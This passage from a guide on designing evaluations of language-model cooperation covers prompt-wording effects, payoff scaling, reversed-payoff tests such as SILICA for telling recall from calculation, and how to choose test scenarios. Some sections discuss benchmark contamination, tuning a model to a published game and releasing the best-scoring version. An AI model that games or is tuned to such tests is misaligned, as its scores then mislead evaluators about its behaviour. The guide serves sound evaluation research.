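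Claude 4.5 Opus cooperates in the stories and defects in the bare games, which may not be a fault. The stories involve patients, voters and civilians, whom the payoff table leaves out, and a low score for Action A harms nobody, so a model could sensibly treat the story as a decision and the table as a puzzle. The reasoning that four of the models wrote before choosing fits this explanation. Where the model reached the best joint outcome, arguments about maximising one's own payoff were 27 points less common and arguments about total welfare were 21 points more common. These are only correlations, and the reasons a model writes may not have driven its choice. Whether or not the change is justified, cooperation in the stories did not predict cooperation in the bare game.

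In a milder test, Cobben and colleagues kept the story and added the numerical payoffs. The stories already rank the outcomes in words, so the numbers make the incentives more exact and more prominent without reversing any of them. Averaged over the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, success at reaching the best joint outcome fell by 10.6 points and equilibrium play rose by 7.7 points. The models again differed widely. The GPT-5 family, Gemini 3 Flash and two small models lost between 15 and 30 points, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o hardly changed, and Grok 4.1 Fast gained.

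In the Coordination games, models matched their own choice about 85 per cent of the time when the options were in the usual order and the payoffs were visible. Shuffling the options lowered this rate by 10.5 points on average. GPT-4o fell from 0.69 to 0.52, about what coin-flipping would achieve, while GPT-5.1 lost 3 points.

The order of the options can matter in this game, although it is a standard example of something that should not. Two players who can't talk need a cue that both will notice, which game theorists call a focal point. The first item on a list is an obvious one if both see the same list. In a published example, Claude 4.5 Sonnet chose the option called Alpha for that reason. The drop shows that the models' success depended partly on both players seeing the options in the same order, but it doesn't prove that the models reasoned badly. Two real hospitals with different software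 might see the options in different orders.

### Changing only the wording

The hospital-supply trial by Greiche and colleagues separates the effect of removing a story, which changes what the decision is about, from the effect of rewording it, which should not. Each of its 40 prompts combined one of two supply arrangements, one of five amounts and kinds of background, and one of four formats. The researchers sent each prompt ten times to each of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, for 800 calls in all.

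The minimal background was one sentence stating whether a shared regional arrangement or separate local ones covered the hospitals' supplies. "Padding" added irrelevant details about stock records. "General background" described the manager's staff and meetings. "Descriptive grounding" explained how the two managers were connected and which shortage procedure applied to the decision, and "normative grounding" stated that the manager's role required following that procedure. None of the five backgrounds specified which action the model should choose.

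The table shows the two effects that Greiche and colleagues measured for each kind of background, in percentage points. The first is the average effect of replacing standard prose with another format, which should be small. The second is the effect of the regional arrangement, which should be large.

| Background | Sol: format | Sol: arrangement | Terra: format | Terra: arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
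| Minimal | 34.1 | 33.9 | 19.8 | 38.6 |
| Padding | 14.2 | 6.7 | 15.4 | 23.7 |
| General background | 27.9 | 51.1 | 30.6 | −2.1 |
| Descriptive grounding | 3.7 | 85.9 | 13.2 | 57.2 |
| Normative grounding | 3.9 | 92.0 | 15.0 | 77.1 |

With minimal background, the format affected Sol's choices as much as the arrangement did. Under the regional arrangement, its probability of a transfer was 37.8 per cent with standard prose, 41.0 with bullets, 94.8 with a table and 88.9 with reworded prose. The differences from standard prose are 3.2, 57.0 and 51.1 points, an average of 37.1. The same calculation for the local arrangement gives 31.2, and the mean of the two is the 34.1 in the table. A researcher's choice between standard prose and a table would have determined whether they called Sol fairly selfish or highly cooperative.

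In one comparison from this set, the standard and reworded prose for the local arrangement differed in only one sentence. Both versions of the sentence said that each hospital's own arrangement covered its supplies, but one was in the active voice and the other in the passive. Sol's probability of a transfer was 15.3 per cent with the active version and 80.5 per cent with the passive version.

The two kinds of grounding made Sol steadier and more responsive, possibly because they clarified how the arrangement related to its decision. But the grounded prompts also mentioned the arrangement several times, so repetition may explain part of the effect. Both models answered without reasoning first, and they might be less sensitive to wording if they reasoned before answering. The trial shows that such effects exist, but it covers only one decision and two models from one company, so it can't establish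 how common they are.

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, found equally large effects in a more familiar test, the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. They gave each model a persona, a short description of the character it should play. Every persona described a strategic player who wants to maximise its payoff, but the format varied between a plain paragraph, a list of bullet points and a table. They ran each version 30 times.

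When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, they cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the persona written as bullet points than with it written as a paragraph. Against a scripted partner that always cooperated, the table version earned 2.00 points more per round than the paragraph version. That is the largest gap the usual payoffs allow, so the table version must have defected, and the paragraph version cooperated, in virtually every round.

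Repetition may magnify these differences. Each player's move becomes part of what the other reads in the next round, so a format that makes one early defection slightly more likely can set off retaliation that lasts to the end of the game. Ye and colleagues suggest this mechanism but did not isolate it in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It can't be the whole explanation, since the format also mattered against a scripted partner that never retaliated.

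Other changes had smaller effects. Describing the two actions as "cooperate fairly" and "exploit" raised cooperation. Showing past rounds as a narrative instead of a table usually shifted cooperation by less than 10 points. The biggest persona effect was about 77 points in Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and only 1 in DeepSeek V3.2. A researcher who had tested only the DeepSeek model would have concluded that the persona's format made little difference, so designers have to repeat the check on every model they compare.

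### Changing the numbers and the language

Researchers can dispute whether two wordings mean exactly the same thing, but there is much less to dispute when the only change is that every payoff is multiplied by the same positive number. If defecting earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3, multiplying by ten makes these 50 and 30, and defecting is still better. All other comparisons between outcomes, and between gambles over outcomes, also stay the same. Game theory therefore treats the two payoff tables as the same game in different units and predicts no change in behaviour.

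Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested that prediction in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*. Their Prisoner's Dilemma is a criminal interrogation with penalties of 0, 2, 6 and 10, which each player aims to keep low. They multiplied the penalties by ten factors, from 0.01 to 1,000, and wrote the prompt in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. Each of five commercial models played against itself, with one line telling each player to be cooperative or selfish. The full design had 10,000 games of ten rounds each.

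Cooperation changed substantially with the scale, often in opposite directions for different models, so the average curve described none of them. The effect also depended on the language. When no penalty was larger than 1, all five models cooperated more if the prompt called them selfish than if it called them cooperative. At larger scales, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did the opposite. Checking that the personas work at one scale therefore doesn't show that they work at another.

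As Han and colleagues point out, the prediction of no change assumes that the player cares only about the stated penalties. The interrogation story stays the same as the penalties grow, and a reader might well think that betraying a partner is worse when the partner faces a penalty of 10,000 than when it faces 0.1. Human cooperation also changes with the size of the stakes, though usually modestly. But neither point explains why models should move in opposite directions, or why a "selfish" player should cooperate more than a "cooperative" one.

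The language results are harder to interpret because Han and colleagues reused prompts that contained an error. The Arabic and Chinese versions describe the numbers as penalties but tell the player to maximise a reward. A difference between English and Chinese could come from the language or from the contradictory instruction, so the researchers treat the five versions as separate stimuli. A designer who wants to compare languages needs translators to check that each version gives the player the same goal.

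### When behaviour stays the same

Not every study finds such instability. Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, tested eight models in the centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to stop the game or pass. The pot starts at 40 and grows by 40 each turn. The player who stops takes 75 per cent of it, and the other gets 25 per cent. If nobody has stopped after six turns, both players get nothing in one version of the game and split the pot equally in the other.

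The researchers tested each version of the game with two kinds of prompt. With one, the model acted as a participant in an experiment, and with the other, it predicted what a participant would do. The results depended more on the model than on the version of the game or the kind of prompt. GPT-5.4 Nano, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-31B stopped at almost every opportunity, while GPT-5.1 always passed in the version with the equal split. Minor changes to the prompts did not affect this pattern.

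This is good evidence that a model can have a recognisable style of play, but the changes to the game were smaller than they look. A model that considers only its own payoff should play both versions the same way. Whoever decides on the sixth turn does better by taking 75 per cent than by accepting half or nothing. As in a Prisoner's Dilemma of known length, reasoning backwards from there leads to stopping on the first turn. The study also did not add the kind of story that moved Claude 4.5 Opus from almost complete defection to almost complete cooperation.

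Some of the stability also looks like a failure to respond. In the earlier experiment with people used for comparison, the prospect of a fair ending led players to pass more often. It made no difference to how most of the models played, and Saponara and colleagues count this against using them to stand in for people. Two of the three models that nearly always stopped, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3.5-9B, also passed a test of the rules less than 23 per cent of the time. A model that doesn't understand the rules may well play the same way when they change.

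The two sets of findings are also more compatible than they seem, because a large difference between models doesn't imply a stable ranking. In *GT-HarmBench*, Prisoner's Dilemma scores run from 0.02 to 0.98, but their average is only 10 points below the Stag Hunt average. Gemini 3 Flash gained 67 points between the two games while GPT-5.2 lost 28, and changes like these partly cancel in the averages. Comparing the range of scores with the difference in averages therefore makes the model seem far more important than the game. Han and colleagues likewise found that most of the variation came from the model and from the way each model responded to the scale.

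How sensitive a result is therefore seems to depend on how much the designer changes and which models are tested. A result that holds across two endings of one abstract game may not hold across two stories, and a change of format that doesn't affect DeepSeek V3.2 can reverse GPT-5.2's behaviour. Nobody can yet predict these effects from a model's size or maker, so designers have to measure them.

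### A small grid before any general claim

A first check can be quite small. The designer picks a few games with different incentives, writes the same few stories for each, and runs every combination. Using one story for all the games avoids the weakness in *GT-HarmBench*, where the story changed whenever the game did. The plasma story can carry four games if the designer changes only how many operating theatres the focal agent's hospital can run:

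| Game | Both share | It shares alone | It alone holds back | Both hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| No Conflict | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

A hospital that cares only about its own theatres should hold back in the Prisoner's Dilemma and share in No Conflict. In the Stag Hunt and Chicken, its best choice depends on what it expects the other hospital to do.

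The designer then writes two more versions of the same four games, one with a different story, such as two companies pooling spare computing capacity, and one with only the payoffs. Each combination of game and setting needs at least two wordings and both orders of the options. Four games, three settings, two wordings and two orders make 48 prompts, and running each 20 times takes 960 calls per model. Twenty runs are enough to detect a shift of 76 points but often too few to detect one of 10. If there is money left, multiplying the payoffs by 100 in a few prompts is a cheap extra test. As with any paired scenarios, the designer writes down the expected effects before running the prompts.

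The designer checks the No Conflict results first. A model that often holds back there has probably misread the situation, so its other choices are weak evidence about cooperation. Next, the designer finds the largest shift in each model's behaviour between wordings that should be equivalent. If rewording moves model A by 30 points and A leads model B by 15, the designer can't rank them, however many runs each score is based on. Averaging over several wordings helps, but the report should still give the range across wordings.

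The last step is to compare the models separately in each game and setting. If A shares more than B in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken under both stories, and also shares more in the Stag Hunt, the general claim has passed a first test and is worth testing on a larger scale. If A leads only in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the results support only the narrower claim that A shares more when each hospital could gain by exploiting the other. If the lead disappears when the models see only the payoffs, the claim should be limited to decisions presented with a story. The health authority can still use a limited claim if it knows which kind of decision its hospitals will face.

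## Testing whether the model recognises the game or was tuned to it

In *GT-HarmBench*, models nearly always defected when the Prisoner's Dilemma was presented as a payoff table without a story. A model can choose to defect by comparing the payoffs or by recalling the textbook answer to that kind of table. Both lead to the same move, so the score can't be used to tell them apart. Recall won't help with decisions that no textbook has solved, such as those the two hospitals will face.

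A canonical game is one so widely published that a model's training data probably includes descriptions of it. Scores on such a game can mislead a designer in two ways. One is contamination, where the training data contains the test or published results about it. The other is overfitting, where a model does well on the scenarios used in development but not on new ones. A developer can cause overfitting by training a system on the game, or just by releasing whichever version scored best on it.

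### Signs of recall and signs of tuning

A model that has memorised a published result will sometimes repeat it where it no longer makes sense. People playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, often defect in the last round. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) changed the payoffs so that cooperating earned more in every round, whatever the partner did. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B never defected in the first nine rounds, but it defected in 32 per cent of the final rounds. The new payoffs give no reason to defect in the last round, but published accounts of the ordinary game discuss last-round defection at length. Three of the ten models with usable data defected at the end in this way.

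A model tuned to one game does well on that game and worse on similar ones, or it repeats the same action in games where that action no longer serves its goal. It may also react to incidental features of the training prompts, such as the labels of the options.

To test for recall, a designer must first decide which published result the model might be recalling. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, argues that models retrieve the textbook solutions of canonical games, while people depart from those solutions because they can't do the full calculation. Teo predicts that models will also depart from the solution in novel games, but not in the way people do. Some of the evidence Teo collects doesn't fit this account, including a study in which GPT-3.5 cooperated 65 per cent of the time in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, well above the human average and even further from the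 textbook solution. A model's training data may include the equilibrium, the human averages and advice about being kind, and recalling each would produce a different choice.

### Disguising the game

Researchers usually try to prevent recall by hiding the game's identity. The prompts in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), for example, never name the game or mention a prison, and the model answers B or Y, for blue or yellow.

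A model may still recognise a game from its structure after the verbal clues are removed. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) used a technique that translates a model's internal states into words. While the model reasoned about a repeated game, words such as "strategy" and the Chinese for "some players" kept appearing in the translations. The paper interprets this as a sign that the model recognised an economic game, but it is weak evidence of recall, since any prompt about players and points might bring up the same words.

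Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, measured recognition and quality of play separately. They used board games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, so their results aren't about cooperation, but a program can calculate the best moves exactly. In one disguised version of tic-tac-toe, players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. The games are equivalent because the nine numbers can be arranged in a three-by-three square whose rows, columns and diagonals each add up to 15.

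Tic-tac-toe appeared by name in 92 per cent of the reasoning summaries for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small Google model. When the researchers added 5 to every number, so that the winning total became 30, the figure dropped to 26 per cent. The model still chose a best move 99 per cent of the time, and its play hardly depended on whether it named the game. It may have recognised the game without naming it, so 26 per cent is a minimum for recognition. A model may therefore recognise a game despite a disguise, and one that recognises a game may still work out its move rather than recall it.

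### SILICA and the reversed payoffs

A better test changes the payoffs so that memory and calculation lead to different choices. Bin Tareaf built a freely available set of tests called SILICA around this idea. It has five environments, each with published human results for comparison:

- a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma
- a ten-round public goods game for four players, with and without the option to pay to punish others
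- a set of one-shot bargaining games: the ultimatum, dictator and trust games
- the 11–20 game, in which each player asks for a number of points from 11 to 20 and receives it, plus a bonus of 20 for asking for exactly one less than the other player
- a naming game, in which 24 players meet in random pairs and try to choose the same name from a list of ten

Bin Tareaf ran twelve open-weight models on a single consumer graphics card, for 9,115 runs in all. Each environment comes in four versions. C0 is the standard form, C1 has a new story and labels but the same payoffs, and C2 also shifts the numbers. C3 changes the payoffs so that players no longer benefit from repeating the published human result. In C3, cooperation is always the better choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the naming game rewards players for choosing different names, and the 11–20 game gives its bonus to a player who asks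 for more than the other. In the ultimatum game, a responder who rejects an offer receives 40 points. In a separate conversation, the models had to say whether they recognised the experiment.

In the public goods game, people start by giving about half their money and give much less by the end. Of the eleven models with enough data, eight gave close to the human amount in the first round, but none did by the tenth, and seven gave more at the end than at the start. Models that were replaying the human experiments should have reproduced the decline as well. This is evidence only against models recalling the whole experiment, since a model might still remember just the usual opening.

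The ultimatum game gives the clearest test. In the canonical version, people often reject offers below about 30 of the 100 points, although accepting always earns more. When rejection pays 40, a responder who cares only about points should reject anything below 40. Only some offers distinguish the two rules:

| Offer | Using the human threshold | Earning the most points |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 20 or 25 | Reject | Reject |
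| 30, 33 or 37 | Accept | Reject |
| 40 | Accept | Either |
| 45 or 50 | Accept | Accept |

In the first design, each model played both roles, and seven of the nine models never made themselves an offer in the relevant range. Bin Tareaf therefore added a fixed schedule in which every responder faced each of the nine offers in the table twenty times under both payoff rules. A model's threshold is the highest offer it regularly rejects.

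Only R1-Distill, a small model trained to reason before it answers, set its threshold where the new payoffs required. It rejected offers of 10 to 37 more than 95 per cent of the time and accepted offers of 40 and above. Two models moved their thresholds part of the way, from 25 to 33 for Qwen3-14B and from 33 to 40 for Qwen2.5-7B. Two others moved theirs in the wrong direction, three didn't move theirs, and three had no clear threshold once the payoffs changed. One of those last three, Qwen3-8B, accepted every offer under both rules, even taking 10 points when it could have had 40.

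Counting only one model as correct may be too strict. A model loses nothing by rejecting an offer of 40 when rejection also yields 40, so a threshold of 40 should be as good as one of 37. By that standard, Qwen2.5-7B was also correct.

The twelfth model, Qwen3-32B, had no threshold in the canonical game. With the new payoffs it rejected offers up to 30 and accepted 33 and 37, which earned it 7 and 3 points less than rejecting them would have. Bin Tareaf calls this the clearest case of a memorised boundary, because 30 is close to the human threshold. But a model that had memorised the human threshold should have used it in the canonical game, where people use it. Qwen3-32B showed a threshold only when rejecting a low offer earned more than accepting it, so it may have been responding to the incentive and misjudging its size.

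An overall rejection rate would have hidden this. A model that rejected every offer would earn the most points possible on all six offers below 40 and lose points only on the offers of 45 and 50, so it would seem to follow the payoffs without having read them.

### Ruling out effects of wording

A model can also fail a reversed-payoff test because it favours one position in a list or one style of prompt. SILICA checks for this by changing one feature of the prompt or set-up at a time. Some changes only present the same information differently, such as putting the persona in a table or reversing the order of the two actions. Others change the content, such as making the persona selfish or telling the model to reason step by step.

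Bin Tareaf found significant shifts in behaviour in 8 of 71 comparisons where only the presentation changed, and in 56 of 111 where the content or set-up changed. Most of the shifts therefore followed changes that could reasonably affect behaviour. But each altered version of the repeated games had only ten runs, so some of the other 63 changes in presentation may have had effects too small to detect.

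Where presentation did matter, the effects could be huge. Swapping the order of the two actions lowered cooperation by 58 percentage points in Qwen3-14B and by 40 points in Llama 3.1. With a persona in table form, Phi-3 never formed a convention in the naming game, though it had done so in 90 per cent of baseline runs. Asking for step-by-step reasoning, which counts as a change of content, lowered cooperation in Qwen3-8B by 99 points. A designer who reversed the payoffs and the order of the options together could easily mistake a position effect for recall, so checks on presentation should come first.

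SILICA is the fullest test of recall in social games so far, but its results cover a narrow set of systems. All twelve models are small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, and larger commercial models may behave differently. The only reasoning model, R1-Distill, completed only part of the programme, with one to seven runs in each altered version it reached. Bin Tareaf also switched off the Qwen3 models' optional reasoning mode. The finding that most models misplace the threshold may therefore apply mainly to models that answer without reasoning first. The data and code are public, but Bin Tareaf worked alone and no independent analyst has checked the results.

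### Do conventions emerge or do models recall them?

The naming game has already prompted a dispute about recall. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) reported that groups of language models usually settle on a single name without central direction, as groups of people do in similar experiments. The models meet in pairs, gain 100 points if they choose the same name, and lose 50 if they don't. Each model sees a short history of its own recent rounds but isn't told that it belongs to a larger group.

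Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may be repeating what they have read about such games. "Observationally equivalent" means that emergent behaviour and data leakage would produce the same results. They showed the instructions to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the set-up resembled a known theory, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and answered that repeating a successful choice was best, but they were less good at predicting the final convergence. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising the game would help, because its structure would still be visible. They suggest inventing a wholly new game, but researchers would then have no human results to compare it with.

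Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) point out in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that the models misunderstood the situation. When they asked several models whether they faced one player or a whole population, every answer was one player. Someone with a single partner should keep using the first name that works. If every member of a group did that, different pairs would settle on different names and the group would never agree. So the strategy the models described doesn't explain the result.

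They also argue that recall can't explain why a small group of agents that always used another name could overturn an established convention, or why populations of one Llama model abandoned a convention even without such a group. No publication specifies which of several equally good names a group should choose. They add that a model may recognise a game and still follow the prompt literally, so recognition doesn't prove recall. But they accept that recall is a concern for the ultimatum game. In informal trials in early 2024, most models said they based their choices in that game on the existing literature.

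The reply is convincing about the outcome, because no model could have looked up which name its group would choose. It is less convincing about how the agents reached that outcome, because a model may well have learned from its training data to repeat what works and to switch after several failures. If so, each agent follows a rule it learned in training, and the meetings between agents determine which name the group chooses. People bring such knowledge to experiments too. Barrie and Törnberg cite research suggesting that economics students reach equilibrium outcomes more often than others.

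SILICA's first results seemed to support the idea that the models were relying on recall. Six models formed a convention within 50 meetings, the earliest point at which the program could detect one. For the five models whose records Bin Tareaf kept, both players chose the first name in the list in each of the first twenty meetings, so they had nothing to negotiate.

Every agent had seen the ten names in the same order, so each could have picked the first. When Bin Tareaf gave each agent its own shuffled list, the same five models still converged on a single name, but they needed between 75 and 129 meetings. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B, converged in only two of three runs and took at least 14 times as long as before. The quick agreement had come partly from the shared order, and negotiation appeared once that was removed. Agreement was still at least twice as fast as in the standard mathematical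 model of the game, which suggests that the agents also share a preference for certain names.

Neither side's account fits this result completely. The models do negotiate, but copies of one model start out with much more in common than strangers do. The finding was also not reversed when players earned points for choosing different names, which Bin Tareaf counts in favour of convention formation. If that means the agents kept agreeing when disagreeing would have earned them points, it should count against them, as it would in the ultimatum game.

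### Training on one game and testing on others

Researchers who train models on games can study tuning directly, because they know what the model has practised. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained a small Google model, Gemma2-2b, only on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Its partner played tit-for-tat, copying the other player's last move. One version lost points whenever it defected against a partner that had just cooperated. Another, the "utilitarian" version, received the sum of both players' payoffs as its reward.

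Both versions learned to cooperate. Tennant and colleagues then tested them on the Stag Hunt, Chicken, the Battle of the Sexes and a game in which the highest total payoff requires defection. They used new labels for the actions and a partner that moved at random. The model trained on the rule against betraying cooperators almost always followed it in every game. The utilitarian model essentially always cooperated, including in the game where cooperating lowered the total payoff.

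The Prisoner's Dilemma used in training explains the utilitarian model's mistake. With that game's payoffs, cooperating always raises the total, so the model could earn its full reward by cooperating every time, without learning to add up payoffs. The rule about cooperators depends only on the partner's last move. A model can apply that rule in any game of this format without reading the payoffs, so the rule's successful transfer is a less demanding test than it appears.

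When Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of the two training labels, the trained models' behaviour changed because the models had partly learned the labels themselves rather than what they stood for. The models also tended to repeat the trained pattern when unrelated prompts without payoffs offered the same labels. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the training and test games are too similar to show that the models generalise. This is a fair objection to the claim that a model has acquired a moral value, but Tennant and colleagues did include the game that exposed the utilitarian model's shortcut.

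Some kinds of practice seem to transfer better than others. *Pedagogical Games* reports that training on purely numerical games reduced harmful actions by up to 35 per cent in quite different interactive environments. The reduction followed training on repeated public goods games, but not on two-player games of reciprocity. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) found that practice on a sequence of increasingly complex games lowered agents' payoffs by 27.4 per cent in a repeated public goods game with punishment.

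He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, show why results on the practised games can't settle whether training has transferred. They trained Qwen3-4B on three games in which players talk and vote to uncover a hidden side, then tested it on three similar games it had not practised. These games measure skill at winning, not willingness to cooperate. The table gives win rates against the same opponent, Gemma-3-27B:

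| Version of Qwen3-4B | Practised games | New games |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.3% | 38.6% |
| Main training run | 81.1% | 54.4% |
| Repeat of the same training | 81.4% | 38.1% |

The two training runs scored almost the same on the practised games. On the new games, the first run gained about 16 points, while the repeat ended with no gain. The repeat had reached 51.4 per cent on them after a third of its training but then lost the improvement. Ten shorter or otherwise lighter runs averaged 75.0 per cent on the practised games and 45.8 per cent on the new ones, so some transfer is common, but its size varies widely between runs.

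### Why a published single game invites overfitting

A developer can tune a model to look cooperative in the Prisoner's Dilemma with few examples, because they can run the game thousands of times for little money, know which answer will look cooperative, and need to change only one choice between two options. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports a substantial shift in GPT-4o's preferences after training on a fairly small set of examples, and warns that the narrow range of examples may have introduced biases. Developers also have practical reasons to train on such games. *LLMs as Machini Moralis* derives training data from games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma to prepare agents for pricing and negotiation.

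Developers can overfit to a game without training on it, by choosing the version of a model that scores best. Suppose a company has twenty equally cooperative versions, and chance moves each version's score by a standard deviation of 5 points. On average, the best score will be about 9 points above the versions' true level. If the company releases that version and publishes its score, the score will overstate how cooperative the model is, even though nobody cheated. Running the game again with the chosen version would remove this bias, but the company may also have selected a version that is more cooperative in this game than in others, and a second run would not correct for that.

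Training for other purposes can change the score too. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) describes models from several families that played copies of themselves and learned from their own payoffs. All of them learned to play greedily, even in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where they had started out more cooperative. Saponara and colleagues found a sudden change in play between successive versions of OpenAI's leading model, and suggest that the company's efforts to make it flatter users less may be responsible. They didn't test this explanation, but designers should still expect to retest each new version of a model.

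### Four checks for a canonical game

A designer can run four checks on any canonical game before relying on its score. The designer should use a separate conversation to ask whether the model recognises the game, because naming the game during play could change the model's choice.

| Check | Result | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Ask whether the model recognises the game | It names the game | Recall is possible but not proven |
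| | It doesn't | Recall is less likely, but the model may recognise more than it reports |
| Write a new story with the same payoffs | Same choices | The choice doesn't depend on familiar wording, though the model may still recognise the structure |
| | Different choices | Familiar wording may have prompted the choice, or the new story supplies a reason to change |
| Alter the numbers but keep their order | Same choices | In a game with a dominant action, this fits both recall and calculation |
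| | Different choices | The model responds to the size of the numbers, for good or bad reasons |
| Reverse the payoffs | Choices follow the new payoffs | Good evidence that the model used the payoffs |
| | Choices stay the same | Recall, a trained habit or a failure to read the payoffs |

In SILICA, whether a model said it recognised an experiment didn't predict how it behaved in it. Asking models if they recognise a game is therefore useful mainly for deciding which games need the other checks. Reversing the payoffs is the most informative check, but the designer has to reverse them against the choice the model actually made.

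The No Conflict payoffs already test a model that holds back in the plasma version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, because they make sharing the better choice. A model that shares in the Prisoner's Dilemma would share there too, whether it had reasoned or not, so it needs a version in which sharing is a mistake. The designer could say that plasma spoils on the road, so that each hospital runs four theatres if both hold back but one if both share. If only one hospital shares, it runs none and the other runs three. Holding back is then best for each hospital and for the two together. A model that still shares has learned to prefer the word "share" or hasn't understood the payoffs. Asking it beforehand how many theatres each choice would keep open helps to show which.

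The same reversed game can expose tuning, especially if the designer also swaps the labels of the options. It will work only for a while, because the game becomes training material once it is published. Designers therefore need to write new versions for later tests. They also need to keep some scenarios from the developers, as the organisers of the Concordia Contest for cooperative agents did.

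## Choosing the situations the suite must cover

New stories and reversed payoffs help a designer check whether a model is responding to the situation it is given, but the designer still has to decide which situations to test. A suite with forty games about exploitation and none about coordination would be little help in predicting how a model handles a case where two hospitals only need to agree on a delivery day.

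### Defining the population first

The population is the full set of situations that the claim is about, and the scenarios in the suite are a sample from it. Until the designer has described the population, nobody can judge the sample. "Social situations" is too vague, because it leaves unclear whether poker belongs. For the health authority, the population might be a year's worth of decisions in which the model controls one hospital's medical stock and its choice changes what another hospital can do. That covers decisions about plasma, vaccines and spare ventilators, but not bargaining with suppliers.

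The designer also has to choose how to weight the decisions. Routine transfers will dominate the average if every decision counts equally, while a few severe shortages will dominate if decisions are weighted by the number of patients affected. Both weightings are defensible, but they can produce different rankings of the same two models.

The mix of situations in a suite affects any overall score. *SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) ran a tournament in which ten models played 22 games from five families. Hidden-role games, the family in which some players secretly belong to an opposing team, supplied 43 per cent of the episodes behind the overall rating, so the rating is weighted towards skill at hiding and finding traitors.

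The imbalance barely changed the overall ranking, which had a correlation of 0.96 with a ranking that weighted the five families equally. But the rankings for the matrix, bluffing and economic games each differed from the overall ranking by more than noise in the ratings could explain. Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model, came last overall but first in three games. A buyer who needs a negotiator should therefore use the results from the negotiation games and ignore the overall rating.

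### Incentive structure

Game theorists have completely mapped the part of the population in which two players have two actions each and neither player is indifferent between any two of the four outcomes. Each player can rank the outcomes in 24 ways, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 pairs of rankings. Renaming the actions doesn't change the game, and there are four ways to name them, so there are 576 / 4 = 144 different games.

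Swapping the two players leaves 12 of the 144 games unchanged. These games are symmetric, meaning both players face the same situation, and they include the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and Chicken. The other 132 form 66 mirror-image pairs. If a game and its mirror image count as one, the total is 12 + 66 = 78. Anatol Rapoport and Melvin Guyer published the list of 78 in 1966, and David Robinson and David Goforth arranged the 144 into a kind of periodic table in 2005. Akata and colleagues tested GPT-4 on the 144 games.

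The Prisoner's Dilemma is the only one of the 78 games that gives both players a dominant action and still leaves both worse off than they could have been. In 21 of the 78, both players rank the same outcome first. The favourite game of AI researchers is therefore unusual among the 78, although the list doesn't show how often hospitals face it.

The classification excludes games with ties, such as Affonso's Battle of the Sexes, where both players get nothing whichever way they fail to agree. Allowing ties raises the number of games from 78 to 726. The classification also ignores the size of the payoffs, so the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma and Affonso's "harsh" version count as the same game, even though exploitation produces the highest total payoff in the harsh one. It covers only games with two players, two actions each, one round and no conversation.

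The ranking of Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 reversed between the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt in *GT-HarmBench*, which is reason enough to vary the incentives. Games that all set private gain against the good of the group can also differ from one another. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) puts teams of five agents into two simulated worlds where they score by collecting apples. In OpenCleanup, apples grow only if somebody spends time cleaning a shared river. In OpenHarvest, picked apples grow back only if enough unpicked apples remain nearby.

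In teams that mixed different models, one cooperative agent kept the river clean for everybody but lowered its own score by doing so. No single agent could save the orchard, because when one held back, the others had more apples to pick. A suite with only the river would lead us to overestimate how much one cooperative model can do for a group.

### Number of players and rounds

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four dilemmas: the Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveler's dilemma. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a price from 2 to 5 dollars. Both receive the lower price, but the player who named it gets 2 dollars extra and the other loses 2, so each has an incentive to undercut the other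 by a dollar.

GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, cooperated about half the time in the two-player dilemmas but only about 20 per cent of the time in the three-player public goods game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who cooperated lost 1 point and gave the partner 2. In the public goods game, a player who contributed lost half a point and gave the other two players 1 point between them. The other players gained twice what the cooperating player lost in both games, so the addition of a third player could plausibly explain the difference, but so could the change in the game's description.

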